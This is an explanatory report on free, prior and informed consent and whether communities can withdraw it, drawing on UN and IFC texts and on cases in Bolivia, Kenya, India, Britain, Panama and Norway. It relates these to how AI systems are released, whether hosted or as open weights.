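# What revocable consent would require for deploying powerful AI systems

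## What is revocable consent?

Revocable consent is permission that people can later withdraw, and withdrawing it stops or changes the activity. For example, a patient who agreed to a course of treatment can refuse the next dose, and the doctors have to stop. A village's consent to a dam is much harder to revoke once water fills the valley. The villagers can change their minds, but by then their fields are gone, a city downstream relies on the electricity and a lender is waiting for repayment.

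Part of the difference is physical, since treatment comes in doses and a dam comes all at once. The rest is that a patient decides about their own body, while a dam affects many people who may disagree, and much of the benefit usually goes to people who live elsewhere.

A developer can release a powerful AI system to millions of people in a day, usually without asking them, and parts of that release, like a dam, may be hard to undo. The most developed standard for seeking consent from whole communities comes from disputes over dams, mines and forests. Under free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), Indigenous peoples may give or withhold consent to projects that affect them, without coercion, with full information and before anyone decides whether to proceed.

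### The four elements

In *Free, prior and informed consent*, a 2018 study for the UN Human Rights Council, the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples examined the phrase word by word.

"Free" consent requires that the people concerned face no threats, choose their own representatives, help set the timetable and method of consultation, and do not feel compelled to join the process or stay in it. The consultation also may not restrict their access to existing services, so consent would not be free if a government held back a clinic until a village signed.

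"Prior" means before any other decision that lets the proposal go ahead, such as a government issuing a licence. Talks should begin while planners are still defining the project, and the community needs enough time to study the information and decide in its own way.

For its consent to be informed, a community should learn the nature, size, pace, reversibility and scope of the project, the reasons for it, the areas it will affect, the results of impact assessments, the compensation on offer and all the harm that could follow, in a language its members understand. It should also have the resources to deal with technical questions. Reversibility matters because a right to change one's mind later is worth little to people who do not know, when they consent, whether anyone could undo the project.

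"Consent" is a collective decision. The Expert Mechanism treats FPIC as a safeguard for rights that a people holds together, so individual members cannot exercise it on their own. Unlike a patient, a villager who disagrees with the majority has no separate right to stop the project, and a villager who supports it cannot consent for the others. Outsiders cannot consent for the community either. *Free Prior and Informed Consent*, a 2016 manual from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), describes a project manager who, after a flood, treated the regional administration's agreement as the consent of the Indigenous people living there. Technical officers had to explain that this was the opposite of FPIC. The community can answer yes, no, or yes with conditions.

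### Where the standard comes from

FPIC rests on self-determination, the right of peoples to decide their own political status and pursue their own development. Anticolonial movements fought for that right, and the two main UN human rights covenants open with it. The UN Expert Mechanism also traces FPIC to the ban on racial discrimination, because colonial powers had justified taking land by claiming that its inhabitants were inferior and could not own it. In 1997 the UN committee on racial discrimination called on states to make no decisions directly relating to Indigenous peoples' rights and interests without their informed consent.

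The practice of seeking consent is older than the human rights law. The 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, between the United States and the Oceti Sakowin, or Sioux, refers to consent, as does Treaty No. 6 of 1876, between the British Crown and the Cree and other nations. Governments often dishonoured such treaties, but a treaty assumes that either party can decline to sign, which most later consultation laws do not.

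In 1989 the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, adopted Convention 169 on Indigenous and tribal peoples, a treaty that binds the states that ratify it. These states must consult the peoples concerned, in good faith, about laws and administrative measures that may affect them directly, "with the objective of achieving agreement or consent". This wording requires governments to seek consent but does not require them to obtain it. Some states, particularly in Latin America, where ratification is most common, have interpreted the convention as little more than a duty to consult.

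The Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (United Nations, 2007) went further. Article 10 rules out relocation without free, prior and informed consent, and requires fair compensation and, where possible, "the option of return". Article 19 covers laws and administrative measures, and Article 32 covers projects that affect Indigenous lands, especially mining, water and other resource projects. Unlike the ILO convention, the Declaration is not a treaty, so its force inside a country depends largely on that country's legislature and courts.

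The Declaration itself concerns only Indigenous peoples. FAO and its partner organisations argue that, on the same principles, everyone a project affects should have a part in the decision. Some forest and farm certification schemes already ask for FPIC from non-Indigenous local communities.

### Consultation or veto?

Consultation is a duty to hear affected people and negotiate with them, but it does not by itself let them stop a project. Whether FPIC does is the oldest dispute about it, and the Declaration's wording does not settle it. Articles 10 and 29 forbid relocating people or storing hazardous materials on their land without their consent. Articles 19 and 32 require states to "consult and cooperate in good faith" to obtain consent, but do not specify what happens if a state does so and the people refuse.

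Governments tend to read the second pair of articles as requiring them to seek consent but not to obtain it. They argue that they have to decide for the whole country, and that one community should not be able to block a mine or a power line that everybody else needs. Many Indigenous leaders reply that a right to be asked is meaningless if the state may ignore the answer, and that self-determination has to include the right to refuse.

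Both readings are before the courts in Canada. In 2024 the nuclear regulator approved a landfill for nuclear waste at Chalk River, Ontario, on land that Kebaowek First Nation regards as its traditional territory. The First Nation went to court, arguing that the regulator should have taken the Declaration into account when it judged whether the state had consulted properly. It won at first, which entitled it to further consultation but not to refuse the site. The Federal Court of Appeal overturned that ruling on 16 October 2026. According to *UNDRIP does not automatically prevail when inconsistent with Canadian law* (Mach, 2026), a report for the Law Times, the court reasoned that Canada's 2021 law on the Declaration provides a framework for putting the articles into effect later, so for now the regulator need only follow the existing law on consultation.

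That is in tension with two other rulings. In 2024 the Supreme Court of Canada found that the same 2021 law had brought the Declaration into Canadian law. In 2025 British Columbia's appeal court held, in a case that Gitxaala Nation brought against the province's chief gold commissioner, that the provincial version had "immediate legal effect". The province has since obtained leave to appeal to the Supreme Court of Canada. The participants include the attorneys general of Canada, four other provinces and the Northwest Territories, as well as Kebaowek First Nation.

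Outside court, Indigenous groups state their reading of consent more bluntly. The Assembly of Manitoba Chiefs responded to the federal government's proposed Bill C-39 on major projects with "No Consent, No Fast Tracking", a headline that First Peoples Law (2026), a law firm's news digest, carried in October. A month later, Kebaowek First Nation turned to the Supreme Court. Its chief, Lance Haymond, said that when governments decide without such consent, "reconciliation remains an empty promise" (First Peoples Law, 2026).

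The UN Expert Mechanism thinks that arguing over the word "veto" undermines FPIC, and its own position is somewhere between the two camps. In its view, the state needs consent for a measure that is likely to have a significant, direct impact on a people's lives or land. A state that goes ahead without it enters "a legal grey area" and must show that the limit on the people's rights is necessary and proportionate. Some national courts have drawn firmer lines. Colombia's Constitutional Court requires consent for displacement, for storing toxic waste and where a group's existence is at risk. Canada's Supreme Court held in the 2014 Tsilhqot'in case that once an Indigenous community has a legally recognized right to control land, others need its consent to use it. The government may still override a refusal if it has consulted, has a compelling and substantial aim, leaves future generations the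 benefit of the land and does no more than is necessary and proportionate.

The better legal regimes give real weight to a community's refusal, but they seldom treat it as an absolute veto. If a state may proceed after a community refuses, a community that consented and now wants to revoke its consent has an even weaker claim.

### Can a community take consent back?

Most guidance on free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) says that a people can withdraw its consent. FAO tells project managers that this can happen "at any stage". The same rule appears in Rainforest Alliance's *Free, Prior and Informed Consent (FPIC) Processes* (2022), written for farms that want its certificate, and in *What is Free, Prior and Informed Consent (FPIC)?* (2022), an explainer from the Institute for Human Rights and Business. The key sentence is almost word for word the same in all three, and FAO's manual is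 the earliest, so they probably repeat a single claim. The Forest Stewardship Council's *FSC Guidelines for the Implementation of Free, Prior and Informed Consent* (2021), written for companies seeking its label for well-managed forests, gives more detailed rules.

The texts differ a good deal in legal standing:

| Text | Standing | On taking consent back |
|---|---|---|
| ILO Convention 169 | Treaty, binding on states that ratify it | No provision |
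| UN Declaration, articles 10, 19 and 32 | Declaration, not binding as a treaty | Silent, apart from the "option of return" after relocation |
| UN Expert Mechanism | Expert study and advice | Consent must be "ongoing", with review and renewal |
| FAO | Guidance for project managers | Possible at any stage |
| Rainforest Alliance | Guidance, expressly non-binding | Possible at any stage |
| IHRB | An institute's explainer | Possible at any stage; further on, if plans change or new information emerges |
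| Forest Stewardship Council | Guidance to a voluntary standard | Possible, but not "arbitrarily" once there is a binding agreement |

The clearest promises of revocable consent are in the documents with the least legal force, and even these may be narrower than "at any stage" suggests. FAO and the Rainforest Alliance both list, as part of consent, an option to reconsider if the activities change or relevant new information appears. A community could read that option as one example of a general right to withdraw, but a company's lawyers would probably read it as limiting withdrawal to those cases.

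The Forest Stewardship Council's glossary includes the right to "grant, modify, withhold or withdraw approval" in its definition of free, prior and informed consent (FPIC). Under its guidelines, the community and the forest company ideally agree, before consent is given, on which events will trigger a dispute procedure and how the community can withdraw. The community may reconsider if the company later changes its plans or new facts come to light. It may also withdraw consent for one activity, such as building a logging road, while letting others, such as tree planting, continue. The guidelines treat consent as continuing as long as the company keeps to the original conditions. If the community changes its mind at any other time, the dispute procedure begins.

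There is a reasonable case for these limits. A company that has built roads and hired people on the strength of an agreement needs some assurance that the agreement will hold, and the council says it wants to keep the risk of disruption low. But the limits also mean that a community that simply regrets its decision has no clear ground for withdrawing, whereas a patient can withdraw without giving a reason.

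The UN Expert Mechanism's study requires that Indigenous peoples be able to consent to each relevant aspect of a project. General consent is not enough if it does not expressly acknowledge the project's different phases or full impact, and the parties must set points for review and renewal. The study states no general right to withdraw consent. It only reports the view of the UN Global Compact, a corporate responsibility initiative, that Indigenous peoples may revoke consent "in some circumstances". Required renewal may protect a community better than a bare right to withdraw, because the developer needs new consent for the next phase, whereas a community that wants to withdraw has to organise an objection to work already under way.

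None of the international texts in the table gives communities a binding, general right to withdraw consent. The strongest basis they offer for withdrawing it is a written agreement between the community and the developer that specifies the dates and procedures. A community's ability to withdraw therefore depends heavily on what it knew and could demand before it signed.

### How AI systems reach people

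How an AI system is released determines what anyone could take back afterward. An AI model is, in practice, a very large set of learned numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it.

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud partner controls. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, the text goes to those servers, the model computes an answer there, and only the answer comes back. The weights stay on the servers, so the developer can change the model or switch it off for everyone at once.

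Other people use a model through another product, such as office software, a phone or a bank's customer service line. The product's maker either passes requests on to a hosted model or installs a smaller model on the device. Users may not know whose model it is, or that they are using one. Changing the model can require the cooperation of the product's maker as well as the model's developer, and sometimes an update that the user has to install.

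The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights as files, as Meta has done with its Llama models and the Chinese company DeepSeek with several of its own. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the files, run the model offline, train it further and pass on the result. The developer may not know who has copies, and those copies keep working even if the developer takes the original files down.

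## Why has free, prior and informed consent so often failed?

FPIC usually fails before a community has the chance to refuse, because the developer or the government asks too late, asks the wrong people, or decides it does not have to ask. The best evidence comes from the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-sector lending arm, which since 2012 has required the companies it finances to obtain FPIC in certain circumstances. Many other development lenders copied its rules, often word for word.

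### The count

*FPIC at the IFC* (Salcito, 2020) reviewed the public records of IFC's investments under its FPIC rules. Kendyl Salcito directs NomoGaia, a non-profit that studies how business projects affect human rights. IFC's standard on Indigenous peoples requires a company to obtain FPIC in any of three cases: its project affects land or resources that a people traditionally owns or uses, relocates people from such land, or could severely damage their most important cultural heritage.

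| IFC investments, 2012 to 2020 | Number |
|---|---|
| Whole portfolio | 2,116 |
| High or medium risk | 1,010 |
| IFC applied its Indigenous peoples standard | 47 |
| Indigenous peoples present | 29 |
| At least one condition requiring FPIC | 19 |
| Documented negotiation with all relevant groups | 4 |

The second row, from a separate NomoGaia announcement, is a fairer starting point than the first, because IFC applies its standards only to high- or medium-risk projects. Some of Salcito's sub-totals do not add up (the projects she lists as meeting one, two or all three conditions come to 18, for example), but this makes little difference to the overall result.

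For each project, Salcito recorded whether the documents on IFC's website confirmed each condition, ruled it out or did not address it. IFC asks companies to document a negotiation process that both sides accepted and evidence that they agreed, and she looked for both. The documents often lacked this information. For ten of the 29 projects, she found no sign that anyone had checked whether the conditions applied.

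She counted consent as absent where she found no disclosed record of it. IFC told her that it holds such records but will not publish them, so she may have missed some communities that agreed. That probably affects few cases because, by her account, IFC had not required FPIC in most of the projects. She may also have counted consent where there was none. A signed agreement does not show that people understood the plans or felt able to refuse, and IFC's standard sets no separate test for whether consent was free, prior or informed.

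IFC agreed with most of Salcito's recommendations, including more openness about how it decides when FPIC applies, but did not accept that it had missed any required consent. It also rejected her finding that its decisions often followed the host government's view of who counts as Indigenous. IFC said it does its own checks "regardless of contextual dynamics in each country", and invited NomoGaia to name other projects that worried it. Several months later, in May 2021, NomoGaia's *Missing Peoples* identified nearly 400 investments in which NomoGaia believed IFC should have applied the standard. NomoGaia examined only several dozen of them in detail, so the full list is of suspected cases.

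More recent evidence comes from single projects. IFC is advising Panama's state transmission company on a power line. CAO (2025), IFC's watchdog, warned that the project could undermine the protections IFC promises Indigenous communities. Bank Information Center's *What needs to happen for the IFC to prioritize the Performance Standards?* (2026) criticises IFC's $900 million financing package for Suzano's pulp mill in Brazil. Suzano had failed to identify the Indigenous people the mill would affect.

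### Asking after the decision

The Mojeño-Trinitario, Yuracaré and Chimán peoples live in Bolivia's Isiboro Sécure National Park and Indigenous Territory (TIPNIS). In August 2009 the presidents of Bolivia and Brazil agreed on a $415 million highway whose middle section would cut the territory in two. Bolivia's new constitution guaranteed prior consultation, but the government approved the financing in April 2010 without consulting the communities.

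In 2011, police violently broke up a protest march on its way to La Paz. That October the government gave in and signed a law banning any road through the territory. Less than four months later, another law called a consultation on whether to keep that protection or allow the highway. Government teams began visiting villages in late July 2012, more than two years after the financing decision and after work had started on the highway sections on either side of the territory.

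According to the government, 80% of the 58 communities it consulted approved the road. Observers from the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH), a Bolivian human rights assembly and the Catholic Church visited 36 communities and found that 30 opposed the road, according to FIDH's *Bolivia* (2013). The two figures are not comparable, because local leaders had invited the observers and steered them mostly to communities that opposed the road or the consultation.

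Observers found that in all 19 of the communities they visited that had received the government's teams, people said nobody had properly explained the road's effects. In San Pablo, officials offered a generator, 150 cows and a school. Villagers also reported hearing that if they kept the legal protection they could no longer hunt, fish or cut trees. The decree that implemented the protection allowed traditional uses, so many villagers had to decide about the road on the basis of false information.

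The legislature later relied on the result. Article 1 of the Asamblea Legislativa Plurinacional's *Ley N° 969* (2017) describes the law as the outcome of free, prior and informed consultation. *New law puts Bolivian biodiversity hotspot on road to deforestation* reports that the law weakened the territory's protection.

Companies that borrow from IFC have also argued that it was too early to seek consent. Salcito found that for oil and gas exploration in Paraguay and Colombia, IFC considered FPIC unnecessary because exploration was temporary and might never lead to production. In India and Malaysia, the argument was that others had already taken or degraded the land, so there was nothing left to seek consent for. A lender that accepts both arguments can finance a project from its first survey to its last expansion without ever requiring consent.

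### When a state procedure replaces consent

Many governments run their own consultations, and IFC has often accepted these in place of FPIC, although its rules require companies to meet its standard as well as national law. One example is the Elecnorte power line in Colombia, which would affect 170 Indigenous communities and ten Afro-Colombian and other traditional groups. Colombia's prior consultation law gives communities no veto, so even a faultless consultation would not have amounted to consent. The communities alleged that the consultation was fraudulent, and a court ordered a new one.

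The same Colombian procedure has worked elsewhere. When the company behind the Puerto Bahía port reviewed its agreements in 2017, four years after IFC's investment, it found that it had kept its promises and that the communities were satisfied. Salcito attributes the difference largely to the Interior Ministry, which judges whether each consultation was adequate but lacks the staff to do so reliably.

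Relying on the state also means relying on its decisions about which groups count. In Brazil, IFC's clients repeatedly left out quilombolas, residents of settlements founded by escaped slaves, because Brazilian law gives them weaker protection than Indigenous peoples. By the end of 2019 the responsible agency had recognised 2,770 quilombola communities, but only 93 had received title to their land.

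### Land titles that split the collective

FPIC is collective, so a company may be able to avoid it by treating a village as a set of separate landowners. In India, IFC financed a cement plant for OCL on land where tribal households held individual titles. According to the project documents, FPIC was unnecessary because the titles were individual and the communal forests were already degraded. OCL's own consultants reported that villagers had believed the company was going to build a children's park.

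IFC's standard partly supports this reasoning. A footnote exempts land that individuals legally own, although the accompanying guidance says relocation may still be a matter for the whole community. Salcito argues that the exemption cannot apply where a project affects livelihoods or cultural heritage, since those conditions do not depend on who owns the land.

The process has also failed people who lacked legal title to their land. On an Indian highway project that IFC financed in 2020, the company treated tribal and low-caste households without papers as squatters and denied them compensation. In China and Vietnam, where villages or the state own rural land, IFC reasoned that Indigenous people's land was not traditional land because it was no different from anyone else's.

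### Who speaks for the community?

There was also a dispute over who could agree to the 2012 consultation in TIPNIS. Bolivia's Constitutional Court upheld the consultation law on condition that the government first settled the procedure with the Indigenous peoples through their own organisations. According to *Legislation and office occupation are latest moves in seven-year fight over TIPNIS*, a blog post, the government signed an agreement with 45 people it described as village leaders. The Subcentral TIPNIS, which holds collective title to the territory, objected. A meeting of village leaders had already rejected the consultation that March.

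The territory's people were also divided. CONISUR, an organisation in the south of the territory, supported the road. Walton writes that President Evo Morales announced the consultation law in response to a march demanding the road's construction. A government that wants a particular answer can therefore often find someone in the community who sincerely favours it.

By September 2026 CONISUR had changed sides, joining the Subcentral TIPNIS and a third organisation in rejecting a new bill in favour of a highway between the same two regions. Erbol's *Indígenas del TIPNIS rechazan proyecto de ley* (2026) reports that their resolution called a 2023 refusal "irreversible" and binding. If Bolivia had completed the road after the 2012 consultation, CONISUR's change of mind would have come too late to stop it.

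### Agreements that people never saw

In Turkana, a poor and arid county in northern Kenya, Tullow Oil did obtain a signed agreement. Tullow ran the oilfields in partnership with Africa Oil, and IFC's $50 million investment in Africa Oil in 2015 obliged both companies to obtain FPIC. In 2016 Tullow asked nearby communities for two four-hectare sites, in the Ngamia and Amosing fields, to drill test wells.

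Oxfam's *Testing Community Consent* (2017) draws on interviews with nearly 200 residents, officials, company staff and others. Apparently only two community leaders had copies of the final agreements. One could not find his, and the other was travelling. Many residents did not know the documents existed, and those who knew about them disagreed about what they had been promised. Tullow said it had extensive paper and video records but did not show them to the researchers.

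Salcito writes that Turkana people blockaded the road and halted operations less than four months after the signing. She does not attribute the blockade to the agreement, but it is hard to reconcile with the consent that Africa Oil reported. However, all but one of Oxfam's interviewees thought consultation had improved since 2015. Tullow Oil welcomed the recommendations and promised to work with IFC on weaknesses such as access to documents.

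Oxfam's more serious criticism was that the talks with communities covered two small drilling sites and too little about the decades of production that might follow. On 1 December 2026 a different company, Gulf Energy, began producing oil at Amosing. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), it aims for 20,000 barrels a day at first and eventually 120,000. Ang'ela's *Turkana residents renew calls for greater share and transparency* reported that residents were still asking for rules on revenue-sharing and accountability before production started. A community that has agreed only to a test well has far less power to object to an oilfield once the oil is flowing.

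### Where agreement worked

The Upper Trishuli hydroelectric project in Nepal is Salcito's best example of a process that worked, though little about it favored success. The dam would displace only 12 Indigenous families, and the land was government-owned forest. At Kabeli, another IFC-backed dam in Nepal, the company had avoided FPIC by pointing out that only one of the 13 households losing land was Indigenous.

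At Upper Trishuli, IFC decided that damage to forest the communities shared was enough to require consent. A foreign consultant and the Nepal Federation of Indigenous Nationalities, an umbrella body with a recognised mandate to represent Indigenous people, held talks with ten communities. They planned the meetings around differences of gender, class and local faction so that the most powerful men would not be the only ones to speak. The resulting agreement combined benefits with measures to limit the damage, and the developer published a full account of the process. Salcito's evidence comes largely from those project documents, so the case has not been checked the way Oxfam checked Turkana.

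IFC's own earlier plan was much less thorough. It expected to base consent on compensation for six families and communal benefits for people who used the forest. The project's success therefore depended more on the people who ran the consultation than on the lender's rules, so it is hard to count on the same result elsewhere.

Some communities have tried to set the rules for consultation themselves. In 2014 the Munduruku of the Brazilian Amazon, who faced plans for dams on the Tapajós river, wrote a protocol requiring the government to consult them before making a decision, meet them in their own villages and allow time for the whole people to discuss the matter. Such protocols settle in advance questions that caused problems in TIPNIS, such as who may speak for the people and where, and they give courts specific rules to enforce. In 2017 a Brazilian federal court ordered that consultation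 on a gold mine follow the protocol of the Juruna people. However, a protocol cannot make a government consult, and it has to leave room for a community to change its own procedures.

Developers have their own reason to want clear consent, because conflict is expensive. Rachel Davis and Daniel Franks estimated in 2014 that a mine costing $3 billion to $5 billion loses roughly $20 million for each week of delayed production. TIPNIS and Turkana both show that missing or doubtful consent can stop work. This is limited evidence that seeking consent prevents delays, because companies that consult carefully may also choose easier sites. The argument also depends on communities being able to cause delay, since a company that expects no blockade or lawsuit would not expect to save money by asking.

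### Laws that speed up approval

Some governments have recently tried to reduce delay by deciding sooner. The Building Canada Act, part of Canada's Bill C-5, became law on 26 June 2025 and lets the federal cabinet list a project as being in the national interest. Once a project is listed, the law treats the findings that regulators would normally have to make as already made in its favour. The government must consult Indigenous peoples whose constitutional rights the project may affect, both before listing it and before setting conditions.

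This puts consultation before the decision, as supporters can fairly say, but a community may have to respond before the detailed studies exist. Once they do, the remaining talks are about how to build the project, not whether to build it. Ontario's Bill 5, also from June 2025, lets the provincial cabinet create special economic zones and exempt chosen projects in them from provincial laws. The constitutional duty to consult still applies under both laws, but as the Canadian court cases show, it does not usually include a right to refuse.

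Bolivia's new highway bill follows a similar order. According to Erbol's *Diputados plantean priorizar la carretera Cochabamba-Beni* (2026), it would declare the road a national priority while promising prior consultation and environmental studies, and it leaves the route open. The TIPNIS organisations rejected the bill on 12 September 2026 and warned that they would mobilise their communities if the authorities went ahead. Four days later, Erbol's *Dirigentes del TIPNIS plantean trazo alternativo al proyecto de carretera* (2026) reported that their leaders had proposed looking for a different route and asked the government to consult the communities on any proposal.

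## What happened when communities refused or withdrew consent?

Some communities have refused a project, and a few have pulled out of one they had joined or agreed to discuss. Early refusals have mostly stopped the work, at least for a time. Later refusals have involved far greater losses, and some people who won in court still had to live beside what the developer had built.

### Before construction: the Niyamgiri mine

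The Dongria Kondh live in the Niyamgiri hills of Odisha, in eastern India, and regard them as sacred. The hills also hold an estimated 80 million tonnes of bauxite, the ore of aluminium. The mining group Vedanta wanted the bauxite for a refinery it had built at nearby Lanjigarh before it had permission to mine. India's environment ministry rejected the mine in 2010, and Vedanta and its partner, the state-owned Odisha Mining Corporation, appealed to the Supreme Court.

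In April 2013 the court sent the question to the gram sabhas, the village assemblies. As Down To Earth reported, the state had three months to put the proposal to them, a judicial officer had to be present, and the ministry would make the final decision based on the proceedings. The assemblies had to determine whether the mine would interfere with religious, cultural and community rights that forest dwellers hold under India's Forest Rights Act, which was not strictly a vote on the mine itself.

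The state chose 12 villages, and between July and August all 12 rejected the mine. Firstpost's *Odisha* (2013) reported that the last vote, at Jarapa, was unanimous. According to Mines and Communities, the court had asked about the villagers' rights to a worship site about 10 km from the proposed mine, but every assembly claimed the whole range. Claiming only the worship site would have let the state argue that the site and the mine could coexist.

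One village's refusal would probably have been enough to block the mine. An Odisha official said so while the villages were still voting, and Sethi reported in *Doors may close on Vedanta* that the environment ministry had reached the same view. In January 2014 the environment minister refused the mine (Goswami and Mohanty (2014), *Environment Ministry rejects Vedanta's mining proposal in Niyamgiri [India]*). The villages' votes carried great weight, but the minister still made the decision.

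No mine had been built in the hills, and the refinery bore most of the cost. India Environment Portal's *First gram sabha nixes mining in Niyamgiri* notes that the plant had been shut since December 2012 for lack of ore. The trade publication Mining Technology reports that Vedanta had to import bauxite to replace the 72 million tonnes it had expected from the hills.

The refusal has held for more than twelve years, despite attempts to undo it. In February 2016 an application asked the Supreme Court to revisit its ruling. SabrangIndia, a campaigning news site, reports that it did not name the village assemblies as parties. The court did not reopen the case. In September 2026 Vedanta's chairman, Anil Agarwal, met Odisha's chief minister and said afterwards that the government had promised to help with the permissions. Business Standard's *Tribals vow to oppose renewed mining push in Odisha's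 Niyamgiri hills* (2026) quotes Krushna Sikaka, who spent more than six months in jail during the original protests, promising the same resistance. Another activist said that new local forums were already campaigning for the mine while leaders of the hills' defence group were in jail.

The 2013 ruling also did little for people on the next range. Vedanta wants to mine bauxite at Sijimali, in the same two districts, where the Kandha and Paroja peoples fear losing streams, farmland and a place of worship. Company officials say the lease area has no waterfalls and that groundwater will be safe (Ray, 2026, *The Protest in Sijimali in Odisha*). Police arrested two activists there in October 2026, including a doctor they accuse of violence against members of the public. Protests followed (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Odisha tribals protest doctor’s arrest; police allege anti-mining violence role*).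 By mid-November, Rout (2026, *‘Sole earning member’*) had counted at least 40 police cases against the mine's opponents, and just five of these covered about 1,000 people, named and unnamed.

Indian campaigners are arguing with the tribal affairs ministry over whether the state still needs village consent before it gives forest land to developers. Nitnaware reports in *Campaign for Survival and Dignity condemns tribal ministry’s latest stand* that they say the ministry's position violates both the Forest Rights Act and Supreme Court precedent. If the ministry wins, villages in future disputes may not get a vote like the twelve held at Niyamgiri.

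### Before construction: Britain's nuclear waste

Britain wants to bury its most radioactive waste in vaults and tunnels up to a kilometre below the ground or seabed, at a site with suitable rock and a willing community. The UK government's *Implementing geological disposal* (2018) sets out how a community in England can agree and how long it has to change its mind.

Anyone can propose an area. If the developer, a public body now called Nuclear Waste Services, thinks the proposal has merit, a working group defines a search area. A "community partnership" then replaces the working group. Its members are residents, local organisations, the developer and at least one county, district or unitary council. The partnership brings the area up to £1 million a year for local projects, or up to £2.5 million if the developer drills deep boreholes.

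The community can leave at any time until the final vote, without needing a change of plan or new evidence. This right is closer to a patient's right to refuse the next dose than to anything in the forest or farm certification schemes. A community that leaves gives up the annual funding, but the developer honours grants already made for that financial year.

The final vote is the "test of public support", held before the developer applies to build the facility. Only residents of the wards directly affected take part, through a referendum, a formal consultation or a representative poll. Each community gets one test, and the process ends there if the answer is no. If the answer is yes, the community loses its right to withdraw, and residents can then only comment on planning and licence applications, like everyone else. Construction and operation would last more than a century, so most of the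 people who live with the facility will have had no vote on it.

The right of withdrawal belongs to the councils in the partnership, and where there are two, both must agree. The government calls it good practice to ask residents first but does not require it. Nuclear Free Local Authorities (NFLA), a campaign group, complained in a letter to the developer that the developer's staff kept telling people the community could withdraw, when only the councils or the company could. The developer may also leave, for technical reasons or to spend its money elsewhere. Under the British rules, one council can keep its area in the process against another's wishes, whereas under the Indian rules one Odisha village could probably have blocked the mine.

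Lincolnshire is the fullest example of a community using its right to withdraw. The county council joined talks about burying nuclear waste in 2021, when the proposed site was a disused gas terminal at Theddlethorpe, on the coast. In 2025 the developer shifted its attention to open farmland further inland. East Lindsey District Council left first, according to James Turner's *Lincolnshire County Council withdraws from talks to bury nuclear waste* (2025). Martin Hill, then leader of the county council, announced in its *County council set to withdraw from nuclear waste facility group* that he intended to follow. Reform UK then won the county elections. On 3 June 2025 the council's new executive heard from the developer, the partnership's chairman and a local campaign group in a public session and voted unanimously to leave, and the council declared the "nuclear nightmare" over in *‘We’re out!’*.

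The Theddlethorpe GDF Community Partnership closed as soon as the county council withdrew. Its *Theddlethorpe Community Partnership comes to an end as Council withdraws* (2025) explained that the process could not continue without the council. Residents never had a referendum on the site, although the county election gave them an indirect say.

Other places left the UK's search for a repository site sooner. World Nuclear News' *Holderness withdraws from UK repository siting process* reports that East Riding of Yorkshire Council pulled out one month after a working group formed there. In Allerdale, Cumbria, the developer pulled out because there was too little suitable rock, according to World Nuclear News' *Cumbrian community exits repository site search*.

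Lincolnshire's withdrawal did the county little harm, but it may have deprived the national search of a good site. In *Nuclear waste disposal*, Jonathan Turner writes that Theddlethorpe seemed to have the most promising geology of the areas under consideration, and argues that the government should stop letting voluntary consent drive the choice. This is a serious objection, since the waste will be dangerous for far longer than any council will exist. But in 2018 the government defended this approach by saying that similar consent-based searches were making good progress in Finland, Sweden and Canada.

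Refusing to host a disposal site also leaves the waste where it is. About 80% of Britain's most hazardous nuclear waste is stored at Sellafield, in west Cumbria, and parts of west Cumbria are now the only areas still under consideration for one. Cumbria already refused in January 2013, when the county council's cabinet voted to end four years of talks, although two borough councils wanted to continue. The Construction Index reported that the government would start its search again, but not in west Cumbria.

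Thirteen years later, people there are waiting for the energy secretary to announce a decision on which communities should go on to deep drilling. The developer made its recommendation in May 2026, according to Cooper (2026), in *What next for UK's nuclear waste disposal plans?*, and one local councillor fears that people will get frustrated "and walk away from the process". Environmental groups already quit the South Copeland partnership in July, according to Cavanagh (2026), in *Cumbrian environmental groups quit GDF nuclear waste talks*. The government's infrastructure reviewers rate the project red, and MPs put its cost at £20 billion to £53 billion.

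### During a programme: Panama's forests

UN-REDD is a United Nations programme that helps countries prepare to cut emissions from deforestation. In Panama it had a budget of $5.3 million for three years from January 2011. Three UN agencies spent the money directly, in collaboration with the national environment authority. Most of the country's remaining forest is on Indigenous land, so the programme needed the cooperation of Panama's seven Indigenous peoples, whose chiefs and kings form a coordinating body called COONAPIP.

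On 25 February 2013 COONAPIP resolved to withdraw, and it informed UN-REDD by letter two days later. It complained that the programme did not guarantee respect for Indigenous rights or full and effective participation. REDD-Monitor, a site critical of forest carbon schemes, published the texts and noted that UN-REDD had recently released its own guidelines on free, prior and informed consent.

No treaty or contract obliged UN-REDD to stop, but within weeks it promised to propose independent mediation and to start an independent evaluation at once (UN-REDD 2013). New activities stopped while two outside experts, an anthropologist and a former executive secretary of the World Bank's Inspection Panel, investigated the dispute. Their preliminary report, UN-REDD's *Note on findings, conclusions and recommendations* (2013), found that the committee planning the national forest strategy had included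 some of the territorial congresses but not COONAPIP as a whole. Officials had also left Indigenous peoples out when they first drew up Panama's climate policy.

COONAPIP agreed to return in late 2013, after further negotiations, and the programme has since closed. The withdrawal was therefore more like a strike than an exit, and its main effect was to delay a three-year schedule by several months. COONAPIP had a strong position because UN-REDD could hardly present a national forest strategy that the owners of most of the forest rejected. The programme could also stop and restart without much damage, because it had so far paid mainly for committees, legal analysis and forest monitoring.

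### After construction: Norway's Fosen wind farms

Two wind farms on Norway's Fosen peninsula, Storheia and Roan, stand on the winter pastures of South Sámi reindeer herders. The energy regulator licensed them in 2010, the ministry dismissed the herders' appeals in 2013, and construction began while the dispute continued. In December 2018 the UN committee on racial discrimination, which was examining the herders' complaint, asked Norway to suspend work at Storheia until the committee had finished. Norway declined, and the last turbines were running by 2020.

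On 11 October 2021 Norway's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the licences were invalid, because the wind farms violated the herders' right to enjoy their own culture under the UN covenant on civil and political rights. A lower court had awarded about 90 million kroner so that the herders could fence in their animals and feed them in winter, but the Supreme Court found that this could not make up for the lost pasture. The state had consulted the herders, but that did not make the licences valid.

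Fosen shows what happened when people who had objected from the start won in court, though it is not strictly a case of FPIC because consent was not the legal test. The court did not say what should happen to the turbines, and the government left them running while it looked for a way to keep both the wind farms and the herding. In February 2023, about 500 days after the ruling, Sámi activists and their supporters occupied the energy ministry. The government then apologised and acknowledged that the violation was continuing.

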